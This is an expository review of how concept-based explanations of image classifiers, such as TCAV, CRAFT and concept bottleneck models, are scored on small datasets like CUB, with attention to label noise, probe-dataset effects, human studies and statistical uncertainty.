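# Quantitative Evaluation of Concept-Based Explanations on Small Image Datasets

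## Concept-based explanations and the questions a score can answer

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's output in terms of features a person can recognise in the picture, such as "red wing" or "striped fur", instead of pixels. These concepts may be parts, colours, textures or whole objects, and the explanation lists them with how much each contributed to the output. Interest in such explanations grew out of dissatisfaction with heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most but leave the viewer to guess what about them mattered.

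*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between a heatmap and a concept-based explanation with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, labelled it "shovel". The heatmap highlights a patch of the picture. The concept-based explanation lists "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear to clear snow from a driveway. If it is true, this explanation is much more informative than the heatmap. But a person chose these names by looking at sample patches, and they may not fit. The network may not have relied on those two concepts, and knowing about them may not help a reader predict its next mistake. Each of these problems needs its own kind of score, and papers do not always distinguish between the scores.

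### A classifier in two steps

Any layer of a trained network splits the classifier into two parts. The first part, $h$, turns an image $x$ into an activation $a = h(x)$, which is a long list of numbers. The second part, $g$, turns the activation into one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. People can seldom interpret a single number in the activation, so most methods represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations. They measure the amount of the concept in an image by how far the image's activation extends along that direction.

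A toy classifier illustrates the second step. Suppose it uses only three concept activations, and a photograph of a bird has beak 2, red wing 1 and water 3. Class A's score is 1 × beak + 2 × wing + 1 × water = 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Class B's score is 2 × beak = 4, so the classifier predicts A. Even here, "how much each concept counted" has two reasonable readings. It could mean the concept's weight in class A's score, which is largest for the wing, or its contribution to the total of 7, which is largest for the water.

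Some methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a trained model without changing it. Others build the concepts into the model. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) starts from this division and ends with nine categories. Three broader families are enough to understand the scores: directions learned from labelled examples, directions discovered without labels, and concept bottleneck models.

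### Directions learned from labelled examples

Someone who already has a concept in mind can look for it in a trained network. The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user collects a set of images that show the concept, such as striped things, and a second set of random images. The user then passes both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups and points towards the striped side. The sets can be small; for the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search and found "arms" more important than the other concepts they tried.

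The vector alone establishes only that activations at this layer separate striped pictures from others. Whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" is a further matter. For each zebra image, TCAV computes how the zebra score would change if the activation moved a tiny step along $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla g_{\text{zebra}}(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 means that for 90% of zebra images, a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score.

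TCAV counts only the sign of the derivative, so the score ignores how strongly a concept affects the class. In the toy classifier, one more unit of wing raises A's score by 2, and one more unit of beak or water raises it by 1, whatever the image. All three concepts therefore get a TCAV score of 1 for class A, even though wing has twice the weight. Wherever the second step is linear, as it is at the last layer of many networks, a given direction can only score 0 or 1. At earlier layers the derivative varies from image to image and the score is more informative, but Fel and colleagues object in the CRAFT paper that the derivative also gets noisier the farther the layer is from the output.

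Even a set of random images produces a vector and a score. To guard against meaningless scores, Kim and colleagues train each concept's vector many times, typically 500, against a new set of random images each time, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. At one layer of the network GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody thinks of. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, add that a concept can be related to a class without accounting for the prediction. Several of the concepts tested may each be mildly related to the output, while the one that contributes most to it was never tested.

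### Directions discovered without labels

The second family does not need labelled examples. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method called ACE. It cuts about 50 images of a class into segments at three resolutions, passes every segment through the network, and clusters the segments whose activations are close together. It then discards outliers, treats each remaining cluster as a concept, and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. For the class "basketball", the top concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Few users would have thought to test jerseys, but the result is plausible because Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

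Later methods replaced clustering with other ways of simplifying the activations. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these are all versions of one problem, known as dictionary learning. Put $n$ images or image patches through the first step and stack their activations as the rows of a matrix $A$, with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Then look for two smaller matrices such that

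$$A \approx UV^{\mathsf{T}}$$

with the squared error $\lVert A - UV^{\mathsf{T}} \rVert_F^2$ as small as possible. $V$ is the dictionary: each of its $k$ columns is a direction, and so a concept. Each row of $U$ holds the amounts of the $k$ concepts in one image. For the toy photograph that row is (2, 1, 3). The methods differ in what they require of $U$ and $V$.

The table lists the four constraints. For three of them, it also gives measurements that Fel and colleagues made on the last layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. Error is the relative error in rebuilding $A$, and instability is how much the directions change when the method runs on different subsets of the images. Lower is better for both.

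| Constraint | Used in | Error | Share of zeros in $U$ | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept per row of $U$ (k-means clustering) | ACE | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Columns of $V$ at right angles (principal component analysis, PCA) | a comparison method in ICE | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| No negative numbers in $U$ or $V$ (non-negative matrix factorisation, NMF) | ICE, CRAFT | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
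| A neural network computes $U$, with few non-zero entries | sparse autoencoders | – | – | – |

Clustering assigns each patch exactly one concept, so it cannot describe a patch that shows both a dog and grass. PCA provably reconstructs the activations best, but its directions capture variation, so it may miss a dog's head if every dog picture contains one. Its directions also change considerably from one subset of images to another, which is a drawback for an explanation. NMF allows concepts only to add up, never to cancel, and the resulting concepts tend to look like parts of things. Its reconstruction error is only slightly higher than PCA's. The choice of constraint therefore largely determines what the "concepts" will be.

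Two NMF methods, ICE and CRAFT, recur in the literature. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) proposed ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. ICE factorises the activation at each image position separately, which gives every concept a location. CRAFT works on crops and averages over position, so grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as the same concept. When a concept still looks muddled, CRAFT splits it into sub-concepts by taking the crops that show it most strongly and factorising them again at an earlier layer.

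Both methods can also reconstruct activations from the concepts. $UV^{\mathsf{T}}$ approximates the real activation, so one can feed it into the second step and compare the resulting scores with the real ones. When the second step is linear, ICE makes the loss explicit by splitting each class score into a part due to the concepts, a part due to the remainder $A - UV^{\mathsf{T}}$, and a constant. The remainder is zero for the toy classifier but not for real networks. With an error of 0.57 it is not small, although it does not necessarily affect the class.

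Two other methods in the family fit the formula loosely. ConceptSHAP starts from completeness, the share of the model's performance recoverable from the concepts alone, and divides the credit among the concepts by Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff. A dictionary is good by this standard if it preserves the model's output, even if it reconstructs $A$ badly. MCD (multi-dimensional concept discovery) allows a concept to be a subspace, in effect several columns of $V$ together, instead of a single direction.

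Factorisation finds concepts in the activations, but those concepts may not have contributed to the class score. All these methods therefore also estimate each concept's importance. ACE and ICE use the derivative from TCAV. CRAFT multiplies the concept amounts in a row of $U$ by random factors between 0 and 1, feeds each altered version into the second step, and calculates the share of the variation in the class score due to each concept, including its interactions with the others. These shares are called Sobol indices.

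### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts and then computes the class from those predictions. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) defines these models by the constraint that the predicted class depends on the image only through the predicted concepts. The toy classifier could be the second half of such a model.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, described a simple way to turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model. They resize a layer to have one unit per concept and train each unit to match a human label. The training images need both concept and class labels, which few datasets have. Koh and colleagues tried the design on grading arthritis in knee x-rays and on identifying birds in CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For the birds, the concepts were 112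 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A single linear layer predicted the species from these concepts, so the explanation is that layer's weights and the concept values.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares three ways to train a model whose first half predicts concepts from an image and whose second half predicts the class from those concepts. The independent scheme trains the two halves separately, the second one on the true concept labels. The sequential scheme trains the second half on the first half's predictions, including its mistakes. The joint scheme trains both at once on a weighted sum of concept error and class error. On CUB, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24 per cent of test images and the joint model 19.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. The joint model did better because training could adjust its concepts to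 suit the classification. This is a reason to be a little suspicious of its concepts, even though they matched the labels about as well as the other models' concepts did (all three models had an average concept error of 3 to 4 per cent).

The design also lets a user correct a wrong concept value and see whether the predicted class changes. A known weakness is leakage, in which the concept values carry information about the class beyond what their names mean.

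In a control experiment that is also relevant to the first family, Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find the same bird attributes in an ordinary network's activations, much as TCAV would. The average concept error was 9.3 per cent. A network not trained to represent "wing colour" may have no direction in its activations that cleanly corresponds to it.

### Three questions

The first question is whether a concept matches its name. Kim and colleagues trained a concept activation vector on ImageNet pictures of CEOs and used it to sort photographs of stripes. The three highest-ranked pictures were pinstripes. The researchers suggest that pinstripes may relate to the suits and ties that a CEO wears. This is plausible, but if so, "business clothes" describes the direction at least as well as "CEO". If a classifier did rely on this direction, TCAV could correctly detect the reliance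 but give the concept the wrong name. Likewise, the "water" in the toy classifier might respond to blue sky, and A's score would still be 7.

Discovered concepts come without names, and people name them differently. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe ACE's concepts in one word, an average of 56 per cent chose the most frequent word or a synonym.

A concept can also be correctly named and play no part in the decision. In their framework paper, Fel and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a St Bernard on grass. The network's activations may well contain a "grass" direction, and a factorisation may need it to reconstruct them, although the class score hardly depends on it. Faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects what the model computes, regardless of how sensible the concept looks to a person. Researchers test it by removing concepts in order of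 importance and recording how the output falls (a deletion test), or by computing the output from the explanation alone with a simple function (a surrogate) and comparing the result with the model's output.

Both tests are indirect, because nobody knows the true explanation. Kim and colleagues created a case where it was roughly known. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network should do well only if it had relied on the picture. All four networks had relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers this varied by network. The TCAV scores closely followed this pattern. This is good evidence that the scores are faithful, but it covers only two classes and a pair of concepts that are unusually easy to separate.

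Finding out whether an explanation helps anyone requires experiments on people. The caption study included one, in which fifty participants looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. They identified the more important one 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Yeh and colleagues, including Kim, write in a review that people were almost always right when they had TCAV scores instead, but the participants described in the 2017 paper saw only heatmaps. The experiment is therefore evidence that TCAV scores were faithful and that heatmaps were of little use, but it did not measure how useful TCAV is to people.

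In a usefulness test of CRAFT, participants studied a few images with the model's predictions and the explanations, then predicted the model's output on new images. CRAFT significantly improved their predictions in two of the three scenarios, so a method's usefulness seems to depend on the task as well as the method. Reproducing the model more closely also does not make an explanation easier to understand. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, PCA reproduced the network's predictions best, but the NMF concepts were more interpretable in their experiments with people.

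The field's terminology obscures some of these differences, most of all the word "faithfulness". Above, it means the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) uses the word differently. Its network has a main branch that gives the answer and a side branch that predicts the class from concepts. The paper reports the side branch's accuracy on the true labels as "faithfulness" and, separately, the share of images on which the two branches agree as "fidelity".

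Whether training with human concept labels appears to help depends on which measure is used. On CUB, it raised the reported "faithfulness" from 61.49 to 62.59 per cent but lowered agreement between the branches from 97.52 to 95.87 per cent. The two measures also moved in opposite directions on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs. A side branch that corrected the main branch's mistakes would score higher on accuracy but describe the model less well. Agreement is closer to what "faithfulness" ought to mean, though two branches can give the same answers for different reasons.

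## The small image datasets used as tests

Researchers score concept-based explanations mostly on a small group of public image datasets, and the choice of dataset limits what they can conclude from a score. Photographs with concept labels let them check whether a concept matches its name. Computer-generated images allow further checks because the designer knows everything that varies in the picture and can decide which factor predicts the class. With class labels alone, researchers can test faithfulness and usefulness, but they have to get names for the concepts elsewhere.

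| Dataset | Kind | Images | Classes | Concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (CUB) | photographs | 11,788 | 200 bird species | 312 attributes and 15 part locations per image |
| Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) | photographs | 37,322 | 50 animals | 85 attributes per class |
| CelebA | photographs | 202,599 | none fixed | 40 attributes per face |
| dSprites | generated | 737,280 | none fixed | shape, size, rotation, two coordinates |
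| 3D Shapes | generated | 480,000 | none fixed | shape, size, viewing angle, three colours |
| Coloured MNIST | altered scans | 70,000 | usually 10 digits | the colour a researcher added |
| FunnyBirds | generated | 50,500 | 50 invented species | five body parts |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs | 60,000 | 10 | none |
| Caltech-101 | mostly photographs | about 9,000 | 101 | none |
| Imagenette | photographs | about 13,000 | 10 | none |
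| ImageNet-100 | photographs | about 130,000 | 100 | none |

Some of these datasets contain many images, but the images in dSprites and 3D Shapes are only 64 pixels wide and vary in just five or six properties.

### How CUB got its labels

CUB is the standard test for concept bottleneck models. Wah, Branson and colleagues (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011) took photographs from Flickr and had workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, filter them. They based the attribute vocabulary on an online tool for identifying birds. The vocabulary has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Five workers marked the position of each of 15 body parts, and the dataset records the median position.

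The attributes were labelled less carefully. According to Koh and colleagues, a single worker with no expertise in birds supplied each label, and one worker might call a belly red where another chose rufous, a reddish brown. Workers also recorded how sure they were, on a scale from "not observable" to "definitely". Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* that this record is very coarse. Each rating covers a whole group of attributes, so a worker unsure between two belly colours could not indicate which two.

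Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows have the label "black wings", every crow gets it. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112. They acknowledge that the vote gives wrong labels when something hides part of the bird, or when the sexes or ages look different. Later work on bottleneck models mostly uses this cleaned version.

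Suppose a species has 60 photographs, and the worker ticked "white belly" in 40 of them. The vote then labels all 60 birds as white-bellied. This label is wrong for ten of the other birds, which are brown-bellied females. In the last ten photographs, a branch or the bird's pose hides the belly, and the worker marked it as not observable.

In one of those ten, only the head shows above a leaf. Training still penalises the network unless it outputs "white belly", which it can infer only from the head, the background or some other clue to the species. At test time, a network that responded only to visible bellies would lose a point on this picture, while one that recognised the species and filled in its usual attributes would gain one. When Koh and colleagues simulate a person correcting the model's concepts, they set a concept to 0 whenever it is not visible, so the right answer for this picture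 is 1 during training and 0 during correction. That 0 can mean either that the belly is another colour or that it is not visible.

Such conflicts are common. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compares the class-level labels with the workers' original ones and finds that they agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Among the roughly 55% of pairs that workers marked "definitely", agreement is still only 84%, so hesitant guessing is not the main cause of the conflicts. The original labels also contain errors. For one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker described its body and tail.

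Given these figures, a model that reproduced every worker's label would have a concept accuracy of about 82% against the class-level labels, yet Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models scored 96 to 97%. According to the audit, a model can score well above 82% only by using cues to the species. This is probably mostly right, but 82% is not a strict limit, because some of the disagreement between the two sets of labels is worker error, which the vote corrects and a good network would not repeat. How high a network could score from visible evidence alone is unknown.

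The audit also trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' labels, without the image. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while typical bottleneck models exceed 70%. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because yes-or-no labels omit gradations visible in a photograph, but it is still large for models promoted as deciding by these concepts.

Researchers have tried to improve the labels or to study the errors in them. Collins and colleagues collected a new set, CUB-S, in which people give a probability for each option instead of a yes or no. Others add artificial errors to the existing labels. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) flips labels at random or in related groups on CUB and AwA2. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) adds 10% noise to the labels workers were most confident about, and 10 percentage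 points more for each step down in confidence. Neither kind of noise behaves much like the errors from the vote, which are the same for every bird of a species. A network that recognises the species can learn those errors perfectly, but it gains little by learning random errors, which differ from picture to picture.

### What a label cannot establish

The other two labelled collections have different weaknesses. In AwA2, all photographs of the same kind of animal share one set of labels for 85 attributes, and some of these attributes, such as "nocturnal" and "timid", can hardly be seen in a photograph. CelebA labels each face separately but has no obvious classes, so researchers often use one attribute, such as hair colour, as the class and others as concepts.

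Even perfect labels would record only what is in the image, such as a bird's white belly, and not whether the network used it. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) uses CUB's labels as the reference for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which compute the class from concept activation vectors in a trained network. An important concept counts as correct if the label marks it as present. A separate score measures whether the concept's heatmap covers the centre of the matching body part.

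One of Aysel and colleagues' photographs shows an American redstart, which has a black throat, but the top concept was "white throat". These models add up weighted concept values to get the class score, and the direction called "white throat" contributed most, so the explanation is faithful to the model even though it describes the bird wrongly. Conversely, a post-hoc explanation of an ordinary network could list five attributes the bird has and get a perfect score, even if the network had recognised the species from the water behind it. Aysel and colleagues call their metrics sanity checks, not direct measures of usefulness.

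### When generated images do better

The designer of a generated dataset controls which factor predicts the class. Suppose the task on dSprites is to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart, and each shape appears equally often at every size, rotation and position. Nothing but shape then carries information about the class, so a network that beats chance must be using shape. If an explanation attributes the network's predictions mostly to position, a researcher can mark it wrong without judging whether it looks plausible.

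This no longer works when two factors both predict the class. In coloured MNIST, a researcher tints scans of handwritten digits, for instance so that most 3s are red. A network can then recognise a 3 by its shape or its colour, and the researcher cannot tell which from the labels or from the network's accuracy on similar images. The researcher has to test the network on images that break the link, such as red 7s and green 3s. If accuracy collapses, the network had relied on colour. Kim and colleagues' caption experiment followed the same logic when it tested networks on pictures without captions.

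FunnyBirds has a less obvious version of the problem. Its program assembles birds from interchangeable beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations are species, so a few parts can be enough to identify a bird, and the network may ignore the rest. But the program can also draw the same bird without wings, and the resulting change in the network's output can be used to check the importance an explanation assigns to the wings. This is harder to do cleanly with photographs, because painting over a wing leaves a patch that may itself affect the output.

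For *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues built a synthetic image set with 16 invented patterns, which a program scatters over a tiled background. The set has three classes, each defined by two logical rules. Under one rule, an image belongs to the class Kallow if it contains an Alorn or a Vornex, and a Krad or a Zandool, and none of four other patterns. Four of the 16 patterns appear in no rule, so an explanation based on them would be suspect.

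The designers therefore know which rule each of the 300 test images satisfies, but not whether a network follows that rule, because they did not control for shortcuts in the background. One network classified more than 94% of the images correctly, but linear classifiers trained on its activations detected the patterns with an average accuracy of only 56.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The network may have represented the patterns in a way that a linear classifier cannot detect, or it may have used something else to classify the images.

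Mirhaji and colleagues also tested 600 photographs of bees, whose labels have the same flaw as CUB's. Every bee in the "hairy leg" group is labeled "dense hair on the hind legs", but nobody checked whether the legs are visible in each photograph.

### Small sets without concept labels

CIFAR-10 has pictures 32 pixels wide in ten classes, such as frog and truck. A bird's beak may take up two or three pixels, so it is hard for a person to recognise as a part. Caltech-101 has larger pictures, but its classes range from about 40 images to about 800. Imagenette has ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, including church, golf ball and tench, a fish. ImageNet-100 has 100 ImageNet classes, but more than one selection goes by that name, so two papers that report results on it may have used different classes.

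Deletion and surrogate tests still work on such sets, but having few classes makes them easier to pass. A golf ball and a church have so little in common that a few rough concepts may reproduce a network's choice between them. The same concepts would be much less useful for telling apart the more than one hundred dog breeds in ImageNet.

Pretraining data may also include test images. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns on the dataset's page that some CUB images are also in ImageNet. Koh and colleagues' bird models, like many others, started from a network trained on ImageNet. The overlap could inflate these models' accuracy, but its effect on explanation scores is harder to determine.

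### Explanations depend on the probe dataset

The concept images that TCAV and similar methods need usually come from a different collection than the model's training data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied how much the choice of this probe dataset matters. They explained one network, a ResNet18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both datasets have labels for objects and parts.

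The first experiment used a simple surrogate that predicts the network's output from the concept labels. For the scene "hockey arena", the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", dog was on the Pascal list but not the ADE20k one. Some of the difference comes from the available labels, because an explanation cannot include ice rinks if the probe images have no such label. Frequency may also matter, since dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones.

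NetDissect, which names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them most, was also unstable. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on whether it used ADE20k or Pascal images. For example, it named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one per collection, and measured the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine averaged about 0.08, although each vector detected its concept well in its own collection. This low average does not establish that the TCAV scores would differ, because two quite different directions could both raise the score for the same class. The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, but concede that researchers seldom have a choice because so few labelled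 collections exist.

They next tested whether concepts are easier to learn than the classes they are used to explain. If a network recognises a bedroom partly by its bed, "bed" should be easier to learn than "bedroom". They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the features of a ResNet18 and scored them by average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks the images that contain the concept first. Because rare things are harder to rank, they adjusted the scores as if concepts and classes were equally rare. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

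Ramaswamy and colleagues examined the five most important concepts for each of ten randomly chosen scenes, according to IBD, a method that splits a prediction into concept vectors and a remainder. For every scene, at least one of these concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom", for example, scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for toilet down to 9.6% for screen door.

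This makes it doubtful that the network first detects a screen door and then infers a bathroom. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scene classes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on features learned for another purpose. On CUB, label errors would also lower the concepts' scores. The finding is best read as evidence that the concept is not easy to predict from the features, which is still a serious problem for an explanation that relies on it.

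The last part was an experiment with 125 people from Mechanical Turk. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and another group saw ten example images per class and no concepts. For each of ten pictures, participants in the concept groups ticked the concepts they could see, and the interface turned their ticks into a score for each of four scene classes. All participants then guessed which class the model had chosen.

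| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Adding concepts increased the work and the number of missed concepts but hardly changed the guesses. The conditions also favoured the concepts, because the experiment used only pictures for which the explanation, given the true labels, matched the model's actual choice.

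Participants then saw how explanations with more concepts account for a larger share of predictions, and picked the trade-off they liked best. Given five options, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than about 32 concepts. They base that limit on participants' preferences and on the fall in recognition. Nobody in the guessing task saw more than 32 concepts, so the experiment did not find a point at which explanations stop working. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and the authors expect that developers might accept longer explanations.

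Later work has only partly addressed these findings. Collins and colleagues list hard-to-learn concepts among the known weaknesses of concept-based models, then turn to the uncertainty of the people who correct the models. Aysel and colleagues still use all 112 CUB concepts but score only the top one, three or five for each picture, which is closer to what a person could take in. Probe datasets remain scarce, and the 2026 audit still calls CUB the standard visual benchmark.

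### How much a small test set can show

Suppose an explanation names the right concept in 70 of 100 test images. Another 100 images would give a somewhat different number, and the standard error measures how different it is likely to be. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent images it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 61 to 79%. It takes four times as many images to halve the interval. With 300 images, as in Mirhaji and colleagues' synthetic test, a 70% score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and with CUB's 5,794 official test images by just over 1 point. But CUB has only about 29 test images per species, so a 70% score for a single species is uncertain by about 17 points.

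Comparing two methods is harder still. If each scores around 70% on a separate set of 100 images, the difference between them is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Testing both on the same images usually reduces this uncertainty, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If only method A is right on 12 of the same 100 images and only method B is right on 4, A leads by 8 points, with an interval of about 7.7 points either way, which is just enough to call A better. Readers need those two counts to calculate the interval, because the overall percentages aren't enough.

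Counting labels instead of images does not make up for having few images. A hundred CUB photographs with 112 concepts each give 11,200 labels, but the labels for one bird are not independent, and all birds of a species share the same class-level labels. Results also vary when the network is retrained. Koh and colleagues report the size of this variation, while Mirhaji and colleagues used a single training run.

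The same caution applies to experiments with people. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, the group with eight concepts guessed the model's choice correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than the group with example images. The standard deviations of accuracy were 24 and 30 points. If these describe differences between participants, and each group had about 31 people, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 14 points on either side of the 4.8-point difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues interpreted the result as little or no advantage for concepts, but the data are also consistent with a substantial advantage or a disadvantage.

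## Whether a learned concept matches its name

Concept alignment is how well a learned concept tracks the property it is named after. A value labelled "white belly" might rise for white bellies, for pale birds in general, or for the few species that usually have white bellies. On many test sets, all three would produce almost the same values. Measures of alignment range from counting correct answers to checking which part of the image the value depends on, and a concept that passes a lenient measure can still fail a stricter one.

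### Concept accuracy and rare concepts

Concept accuracy is the share of images on which the predicted concept agrees with the label. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test images (5%) show a bird with a red crown. A detector that always answers "absent" is right on 950 images and scores 95%. A detector that finds 40 of the 50 crowns but raises 60 false alarms is right on 930 images and scores 93%. Accuracy therefore ranks the first detector higher, even though it never finds a red crown. Concepts this rare can occur in the cleaned CUB labels, which keep any attribute that at least 10 of the 200 species (5%) have.

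Measuring error rates separately for present and absent concepts avoids this problem. Mirhaji and colleagues estimate both rates for every concept and combine them with the concept's frequency. The working detector above detects a red crown in 80% of birds that have one and 6.3% of birds that don't. Because red crowns are rare, only 40 of its 100 detections are correct, so an explanation that mentions a red crown should be trusted no more than that.

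Another remedy is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher value than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, however rare the concept is. But neither remedy shows how a detector recognizes the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that the linear classifiers behind concept activation vectors often reach high accuracy by relying heavily on spurious correlations, or features that happen to occur with the concept in the data.

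### The concept alignment score

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed a score for models that represent each concept by several numbers instead of one. Their own model, a variant of the concept bottleneck, uses 16 numbers per concept on CUB. The concept alignment score takes one concept at a time, clusters the test images by those numbers, and checks whether the images in a cluster share the same label:

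$$h = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid \Pi)}{H(C)}$$

$H(C)$ is the entropy of the labels, which measures their uncertainty, and $H(C \mid \Pi)$ is the entropy left once the cluster is known. If 50 of 100 birds have white wings, and one cluster of 50 birds contains 40 of them while the other contains 10, knowing the cluster reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72, so $h$ is 0.28. The score averages $h$ over all concepts and over numbers of clusters from two up to the number of test images, in steps of 50 to save time.

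When each cluster holds only one image, every cluster is perfectly uniform whatever the representation contains, and this raises the average. For a concept present in half the images, with clusters of equal size, random numbers would score about 49%. A score of 80% is therefore much less impressive than it would be if random numbers scored zero.

The score has a more serious problem on CUB, where an ordinary network trained without concept labels scored 82.1%, higher than two standard bottleneck models (81.2% and 80.8%) but lower than the concept embedding model (86.1%). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that many CUB concepts are active only for particular species, so a network that groups birds by species also produces clusters with uniform concept labels. On CelebA, where they built the classes from balanced attributes, the network without concept labels scored lowest of the five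 models, at 71.7%.

Another result in the same paper suggests that CUB's concepts closely follow its species. After training a concept embedding model on 28 of the 112 concepts, the researchers fitted linear classifiers to its concept layer to predict the other 84. These classifiers reached 94.3% accuracy, close to the model's 95.5% on the concepts it was trained on. The researchers take this as evidence that the representation is interpretable, but it could equally mean that the network recognised the species and inferred its usual attributes.

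### Purity scores

A concept value can predict its own label perfectly and still carry information about other concepts. Some overlap is legitimate. Birds with yellow breasts, for example, often have yellow bellies. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the overlap between learned concepts with the overlap between the true labels.

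For their oracle impurity score, they train a small network to predict the label of concept $j$ from the learned value of concept $i$ and record its AUC. Doing this for every pair of $k$ concepts fills a matrix $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$. They fill a second matrix, $\pi(c, c)$, by predicting each label from the other labels. The score measures the distance between the two:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c) \rVert_F$$

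The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the factor $2/k$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. For example, with two concepts, white wing and white belly, the score is 0.3 if the true wing label predicts the belly with an AUC of 0.6, the learned wing value predicts it with an AUC of 0.9, and the other three entries agree. Missing information also raises the score, so a high value may mean that concepts are mixed together or that the model predicts them badly.

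To test the oracle impurity score, the researchers made 3,000 artificial examples with five mildly correlated concepts and represented them in two ways. In the pure version, a present concept gets a random value between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one gets a value between 0 and 0.05. The impure version divides each of these ranges into 16 slices and uses the choice of slice to encode the other four concepts. Rounding the values gives the correct label for every concept in both versions, so their accuracy is identical. The impurity score was 4.7% for the pure version and 22.6% for the impure one.

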